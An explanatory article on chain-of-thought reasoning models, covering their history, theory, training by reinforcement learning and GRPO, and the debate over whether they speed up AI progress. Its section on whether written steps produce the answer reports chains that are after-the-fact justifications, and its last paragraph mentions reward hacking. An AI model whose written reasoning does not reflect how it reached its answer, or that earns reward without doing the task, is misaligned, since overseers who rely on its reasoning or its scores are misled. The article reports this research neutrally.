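# Chain-of-thought reasoning models and whether they speed up AI progress

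## What reasoning models are and what it means to ask whether they speed up progress

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. By the end of 2025 most new language models were reasoning models, and by November 2026 some of the strongest had no setting to turn the steps off. Reasoning models did far better than their predecessors in mathematics and programming, and during 2025 forecasters disagreed about whether this would speed up AI progress as a whole. Much of the disagreement is about whether computing power goes into building models or running them, and some of it is about what "faster" means.

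### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The software repeats this until the answer is complete. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 rounds of computation, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow it.

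The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training is the process of finding good values for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, distinguishes two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an immense amount of material, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of general knowledge but hasn't been specifically trained to be helpful or solve problems. Developers train it to do these things in the second stage, post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and its weights are adjusted to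 make rewarded answers more likely. For reasoning models, the reward comes mostly from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right.

People in the field call the computation used to train and run a model "compute", and they measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A developer uses training compute once per model, however many people use the model. Run-time compute, also called inference compute, is what the model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a one-line answer uses far more run-time compute than a model that writes only the line, even if both took the same amount of compute to train.

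### Chains of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the intermediate steps "chain of thought" two years before the first reasoning model. One of its examples is a school arithmetic question. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? The researchers, who worked at Google, put a solved problem about tennis balls in front of the question. When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the solved problem showed its working, the model wrote out its working too and got the right answer: 23 minus 20 is 3, and 3 plus 6 is 9. The researchers used the same model both times and changed only the text in front of the question.

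Users applied this technique themselves, through their prompts. According to an early 2025 essay in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, models such as the original GPT-4 gained little when users simply asked them to think for longer. Better prompts helped somewhat, but with sharply diminishing returns as the chains grew. Reasoning models differ because their developers have trained them, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce long, useful chains without being asked.

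The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle, using responses adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. These steps come after the answer, so they cannot change it. The reasoning model goes through the clues first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. Its reasoning is flawed, and one sentence gives reasons that make little sense for why the pencil and the candle fit well. But it wrote out alternatives before choosing one, and its answer was correct.

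Vendors usually call writing such a chain before the answer "thinking", which is a convenient label whether or not the process resembles human thought.

### From o1-preview to thinking by default

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also gave results for the full o1, which was still in development. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1-preview solved about 45%. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% according to the announcement's text and 9% according to its appendix. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Epoch AI also measured a large improvement. Its *o1-preview* page lists 31% for o1-preview on mock versions of the exam, against 6% for OpenAI's May 2024 model. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people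 preferred o1-preview's answers by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some tasks that were mainly about language.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of each chain of thought and said little about how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed much of that secrecy on 20 January 2025, when it released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on a par with o1, and it published a technical report and the model's weights, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In an experimental version that had no other post-training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the typical response grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Other developers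 now had a method to follow and a source of worked solutions for distillation, which means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek released six smaller models trained this way along with R1.

At this point a reasoning model was still a separate product, which users chose for hard problems. On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released what it called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) explains that users could have the same model answer at once or write a chain first, and that software developers could cap the chain at any number of tokens up to 128,000. This let customers choose how much run-time compute to buy. Output cost $15 per million tokens, including the tokens of the chain, so a 500-token answer without a chain cost less than one cent, while a chain of the maximum length cost about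 $1.92.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, published on 7 August 2025, describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them for the user according to the conversation. By the end of 2025, most new large language models reasoned in steps as a matter of course, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The review reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on a composite index of benchmarks with reasoning switched on and 55 with it switched off, but used more than 20 times as many tokens with reasoning on (160 million, compared with 7.4 million).

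During 2026 the option to turn thinking off began to disappear, a change clearest in Anthropic's documentation. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had thinking on by default, and users could disable it at all but the highest settings. Claude Fable 5 returns an error to anyone who tries to disable it, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists thinking as always on in two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 dates from 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking.

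A model whose thinking is "always on" still varies the length of its chain with the question, and users set a general level of effort. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* guide says that at the lowest level the model skips the chain for simple tasks, at the level called "high" it almost always writes one, and at the top level nothing limits the chain's length. Keeping thinking on makes it harder to measure how much reasoning contributes, because researchers can't cleanly compare the same model's scores with and without a chain, as they can with Gemini 3 Flash.

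### The question in early 2025

For about a decade, developers had improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. Towards the end of 2024, people in the industry began to doubt that this was still working, and Edd Gent in *IEEE Spectrum* (2025) recounts how the underwhelming performance of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, strengthened the doubt. Reasoning models arrived at this time and gave developers two new quantities to increase. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. The charts behind this claim plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used, which greatly affects how long developers can keep taking such steps. Forecasters therefore had to judge whether the new quantities would only make up for weakening gains from size or would add to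 gains that continued.

The *Gradient Updates* essay discusses two possible futures that the philosopher Toby Ord raised. In one, pre-training is near its limits, so companies put their next large increases in computing into longer thinking for customers, which could leave the pace of progress about where it was. In the other, companies keep most of their computing for themselves, have reasoning models write out solutions to problems, train the next models on those solutions, and repeat the process. This feedback loop could in principle make progress accelerate for as long as it runs.

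"Speeding up" can mean different things, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and has been rising by 6 points a year when a new technique appears. The technique might produce a one-time jump, with an extra 6 points in the first year, after which the index goes back to rising by 6 a year. It might produce a steeper slope, with the index rising by 14 points every year from then on. Or it might produce compounding, in which the yearly rise itself keeps growing; in the table it starts at 6 points and doubles each year.

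| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| One-time jump | 100 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| Steeper slope | 100 | 114 | 128 | 142 | 156 |
| Compounding | 100 | 106 | 118 | 142 | 190 |

The one-time jump puts the index exactly one year ahead, so it reaches in year 4 the level it would have reached in year 5, and in year 14 the level it would have reached in year 15. That gain is permanent, but it hardly changes a long-range forecast. The steeper slope does change the forecast, because the index would reach 190 in six to seven years instead of fifteen. With compounding, it would take four years, although the first year would look the same as no change.

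An observer cannot distinguish these cases from a single reading of the index. In year 2 the jump and the compounding path both stand at 118, and in year 3 the compounding path and the steeper slope both stand at 142. Distinguishing them takes several consecutive readings, and even those can mislead, because a jump can happen gradually. If the extra 6 points were spread over two years, the index would rise by 9 points a year for those two years, and an observer at the end of the second could easily mistake a temporary gain for a faster trend.

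The real data contain a step of about this size. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives o1-preview a score of 134, 6 points above the OpenAI model released four months earlier. The step is only 4 points if o1-preview is instead compared with an Anthropic model from June 2024, which scored 130. Either figure is compatible with all three kinds of speeding up, and forecasters in early 2025 had only a handful of reasoning models on which to base their guesses.

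Ege Erdil, another contributor to *Gradient Updates*, predicted that AI progress would accelerate in 2025. The Epoch AI essay said AI would probably outdo the best human mathematicians at proving theorems within three years. But it described reasoning models as one more innovation in a long series, and said most economically valuable work would probably be much harder to automate.

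## Why writing out steps helps a model solve a problem

Writing out steps helps mainly because it lets a model carry out a longer sequence of operations in which each uses the results of earlier ones. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The network turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists up the stack. Each layer updates every list, using the layer below's output for that token and earlier ones. Much of this work happens in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another. A model with 80 layers updates each list 80 times, however hard the question is.

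The network makes its prediction at the top of its stack of layers. When layer 30 processes a token, it can use layer 29's results for earlier tokens, but not layer 70's. A result from a high layer can reach the lower layers only as a written token. Once the software adds that token to the text, the next pass starts from it and runs it through every layer.

A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text, much as a person does on paper. To multiply 47 × 36, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then find these two numbers in the text and add them to get 1,692. If it answers at once, it must get the opening digits of the product right in the pass that writes them, although those digits depend on both partial products and the carries. A large model may well manage this product in one pass, but longer numbers need more partial products and carries while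 the model's number of layers stays the same.

Writing out steps may also limit the errors that can build up because the values inside a network are never quite exact. When the software picks the token "282", the next pass starts from exactly that token. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that this rounding explains why models are perfectly accurate on short tasks. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) reports a proposal that a chain also helps by bringing relevant information into the text, where later steps can use it.

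### What theorists have proved

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the serial account precise for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, say). They proved that for any such family of transformers, there is a problem size at which none of them can always give the right answer directly. The transformers fail because the arithmetic, though modest in total, can't be done in a fixed number of parallel rounds.

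They also proved that a small transformer can solve both tasks if it writes out its steps. Five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, and the width need not grow with the size of the problem. The transformer takes each token it writes back in as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the chain.

The impossibility proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real networks do. It also assumes that a class of problems called TC⁰ is smaller than another called NC¹, which most specialists believe but no one has proved. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the size of the input.

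Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps a model needs. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight, and they found no concrete problem that such a short chain would make solvable. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Following five cards through a long series of swaps is one such task. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, although Merrill and Sabharwal think so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*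 (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate any computer program if the chain's length is unlimited. In the proofs, the written tokens record the contents of the computer's memory, and the model carries out the program one step at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the part of a layer that looks up earlier tokens. They also concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. The impossibility results do not give the problem size at which a particular commercial model will fail.

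Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million training examples for each. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost perfect on all four, even on systems of five equations, where a correct solution takes about 500 tokens. Networks of three to five layers trained only on questions and answers mostly scored below 60%. On the arithmetic task, a three-layer network still scored above 95% when 30% of its training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token. Another, trained on expressions with up to 15 operators, also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it had learned something of the method rather than just memorising examples.

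### The first experiments

Experimenters found the effect before theorists explained it. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. The models became better at adding long numbers, evaluating polynomials and predicting what short computer programs would do.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues tested their prompts with worked examples on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved about 57% of the problems when the prompt included eight worked examples, compared with 18% when the examples showed only answers. Smaller models gained little or nothing.

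Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had the model write many chains for the same question and took the most common final answer. This works when sound chains agree and faulty ones end in different wrong answers. It scored about 18 percentage points higher on GSM8K than a single chain.

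In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets to find which tasks benefit from a chain of thought. Chains helped a great deal in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did about as well without a chain unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The serial account would predict this, because a calculation may take many more dependent steps than recalling a fact.

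Sprague and colleagues published in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, and mainly studied models prompted to write out their steps. Models trained to reason can do better than non-reasoning models even with the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, giving both the same token budget and letting the counterparts spend theirs on repeated attempts. The two scored about the same on MATH-500, an older mathematics benchmark, but the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME exam and led by more on the 2025 one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer exams required more reasoning or had leaked less into the training data.

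### Habits in trained chains

A trained chain is usually less tidy than a textbook solution. The model splits a task into parts, checks results, goes back when something looks wrong and tries other methods. Suppose that in the multiplication above it mistakenly writes 47 × 30 = 1,310, which leads to 1,592. It might then check the answer by calculating 50 × 36 = 1,800 and subtracting 3 × 36 = 108, which gives 1,692. The results differ, so it returns to the first line and finds the mistake. It can't erase that line, but it can write a correction, and the tokens that follow can depend on it.

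Shojaee and colleagues examined the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its chain of thought, using puzzles for which a simulator could check each one. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones, which wasted tokens. On medium-difficulty puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late, so the extra attempts helped. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early mistake.

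### Does reasoning collapse on harder puzzles?

That last result was part of a larger claim, published by Shojaee and colleagues in June 2025, that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain difficulty. They tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well or better with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

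Two further findings suggested that the models did not fail only because they ran out of tokens. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt gave them the full procedure for solving the puzzle.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. His strongest point was that the Apple team had counted unsolvable cases of a puzzle called River Crossing as failures. In the puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. He also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the lists of moves were so long. When he asked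 several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

The Apple team dropped the impossible cases and the largest towers from a revised version of its paper, but kept its conclusion. Length seems a poor explanation for the failures at eight disks. That solution has 255 moves, which would take about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the models could write up to 64,000. Their first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen's program test shows that the models knew the method, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they could carry it out.

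Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved cases with 100 pairs once the boat was large enough. The hard cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. These results support Apple's finding on the Tower of Hanoi, but suggest that much of its River Crossing result came from faulty tests.

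Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation for the half that held up. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. One was a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt gave a rule for every move, so the models had nothing to work out. Accuracy collapsed all the same, and it followed a curve that the researchers had derived from small errors in attention building up until they tip the model into a wrong token. In its general form the curve has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When there are two such directions, it reduces to

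accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Nothing in the model changes between the first figure and the last, yet on a chart it looks like a collapse.

The curve fitted nearly every task. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted again when the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method. A good fit can't rule out other causes. These tasks also mainly require the model to execute a method, so we can infer little from them about problems where it must find the method itself. But the result does make a sudden drop in accuracy weaker evidence of a failure of reasoning. The curve also implies that a model with a quarter of the noise could handle tasks twice as long at the same accuracy.

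If accumulated error is the trouble, correcting errors along the way should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system called a language model separately for each move and repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and only one wrong answer competes, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves, or roughly a 1% chance of any mistake in the whole task. The researchers, most of them at the company Cognizant, completed the task without an error and found that small models without reasoning training were sufficient. But they had decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, and for most real work, deciding that is a large part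 of the problem.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A correct answer after a sensible chain of thought doesn't prove that the chain produced it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought to thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The serial account also requires this feedback. If the model's answer is in effect fixed before the first step, the chain is only a justification added afterwards, as in the "sugar cube" answer to the riddle.

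*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that a chain of thought only imitates the form of reasoning in the model's training data. This matters for unfamiliar problems, where the model may have no suitable pattern to imitate. But writing out steps can still help a model that only imitates, because if it imitates long multiplication correctly, line by line, it still gets the product.

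Researchers can test whether the chain contributes to the answer by cutting it short or altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used such a test on small models throughout reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They cut each chain after every token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from that with the whole chain. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer with almost none of the chain.

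The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, became more accurate with training, but its chains of thought didn't reliably matter more to its answers. The score for how much they mattered fell on 19 of 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second model also tried to work out the answer from the chain alone, and on 17 tasks the chains became less adequate for this during training.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without a chain. On tasks where the chains had scored low on both measures, this version did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the version that wrote chains did 18 points better. This fits the serial account fairly well, since a chain shouldn't help on a task the model can learn to do in one pass. However, the models in the study were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the researchers chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already partly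 do. The proportion of idle chains may be quite different in the strongest models.

A model that barely uses its chains may also be less accurate than it could be. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the chains had contributed almost nothing and first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, with the final answers removed. After the same reinforcement learning, accuracy reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets of solutions, compared with about 30% without them, and the answers depended much more on the chains. The model had apparently learned a shortcut even though it could have learned a better method. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an extra reward for chains that affected the answer, which made the chains matter more but left accuracy about the same.

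## How a model is trained to reason

Developers train a reasoning model mainly by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that reach the right answer. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The method requires a large stock of problems, an automatic way to check answers, and a base model that already gets some of the problems right, but nobody has to write out worked solutions.

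In each round of training, the software gives the model a problem and has it write a group of attempts, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A checking program then scores every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of successful attempts become more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. The adjusted model attempts the next problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

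### From scores to adjustments

DeepSeek makes these adjustments with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO rates each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. This rating, the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std,

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

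Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

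If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a serious limit on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time.

The software then changes the weights to increase the objective

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βD.

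G is the number of attempts in the group, and Σᵢ means a sum over all attempts. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the model's current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights. Implementations usually compute it separately for each token.

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so the software makes several updates from each batch, and without a limit these could change the model too much based on a few attempts. With ε = 0.2, raising the ratio for a right attempt from 1 to 1.2 increases its term from 1.73 to 2.08. Above 1.2, the term stays at 2.08, so there is no gain from raising the ratio further. For a wrong attempt, there is no gain from lowering the ratio below 0.8. The last term, βD, is a penalty, where D measures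 how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a saved reference copy and β sets the penalty's weight.

The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, instead of comparing attempts with one another. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computation and is easier to run.

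GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a chain contains a mistake and later corrects it, a right final answer reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Training still works because, over many attempts, useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. GRPO learns from both right and wrong attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that if it kept only the right ones and weighted them equally, it would amount to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own solutions. A forerunner called STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) worked roughly this way. The model wrote chains of thought, the researchers fine-tuned it on those that ended in right answers, and they repeated the process.

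### R1-Zero

DeepSeek tried using only this loop before building R1. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples. This produced R1-Zero, the experimental version that reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek prompted the model only to write its reasoning and then an answer, each between set markers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the markers.

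Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. When DeepSeek had the finished model answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. On MATH, a broader set of competition problems, the model soon solved more than 90% of the easier ones, and its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

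R1-Zero was not rewarded for length, but its responses kept getting longer, presumably because longer attempts succeeded more often. Words that signal checking or doubt, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. In one algebra solution, an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and said the model had developed such habits by itself.

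The word "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the new limit caused part of the late change. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model was trained on many web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and it could have picked up some of its reasoning habits from them.

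DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a model that hasn't been exposed to a reasoning model's chains of thought. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary post-trained version. The gains therefore don't depend on earlier exposure to such chains, although researchers still dispute whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

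The results depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve. This is expected under GRPO, because a model that rarely succeeds gets little training signal. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that initial skill at the task matters more than size itself.

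### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages, alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and published scores for the intermediate versions. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of comparisons on general requests in which a judge model preferred the DeepSeek model's answer.

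| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

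For the first stage, DeepSeek took R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. This made the model more pleasant to use but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The second stage recovered most of the loss. It included a reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains readable but slightly reduced performance.

In the third stage, the model generated many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on both sets. This is one iteration of the feedback loop Toby Ord described, in which a reasoning model generates the training data for its successor. This iteration raised the AIME score by about 4 points.

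After all four stages, R1 was only about 2 points ahead of R1-Zero on that exam. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% compared with 88.1%. The extra stages mostly made the model more useful in general. Renting the computing for R1-Zero and R1 would have cost about $294,000 in total, not counting the base model.

### Passing reasoning on by distillation

DeepSeek made the six smaller models it released with R1 by fine-tuning other companies' models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times as many as GPT-4o. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%, close to R1's score.

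DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47%. One likely reason is that a worked solution gives the student a target at every token, while an attempt in reinforcement learning gets a single score. The mathematics solutions averaged about 6,000 tokens. A student trained on worked solutions also doesn't have to find a good method by chance before learning it.

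Distillation lets a developer with little computing power catch up quickly once someone else has published a strong model or its outputs. But the skills it transfers can be narrow. The 1.5-billion-weight model beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse on graduate-level science questions (33.8% compared with 49.9%) and on programming problems. DeepSeek also expects that surpassing the best existing models will still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

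### Rewarding each step

Grading only the final answer gives full marks to a chain in which two errors cancel out, and none to a chain that goes wrong only in its last line. Process supervision instead scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, and people labelled 800,000 of the steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers then trained one reward model, a network that scores solutions, on these labels and another only on whether final answers were right.

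Each reward model had to choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The one trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, and its lead over the one trained on final answers grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap may partly reflect that difference. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

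Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model that chooses well may not work as well for training. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that supervising each step and supervising only the final answer led to similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Errors in the reward model also matter more during training, because the model being trained keeps changing in whatever direction raises its scores, including towards bad steps that the reward model scores highly.

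DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. It found that steps were hard to define outside mathematics and hard to label reliably without people. It also concluded that using a learned judge of steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which explores many continuations and keeps the promising ones, as the Go program AlphaGo does. But a text has vastly more possible continuations than a game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a judge good enough to guide the search.

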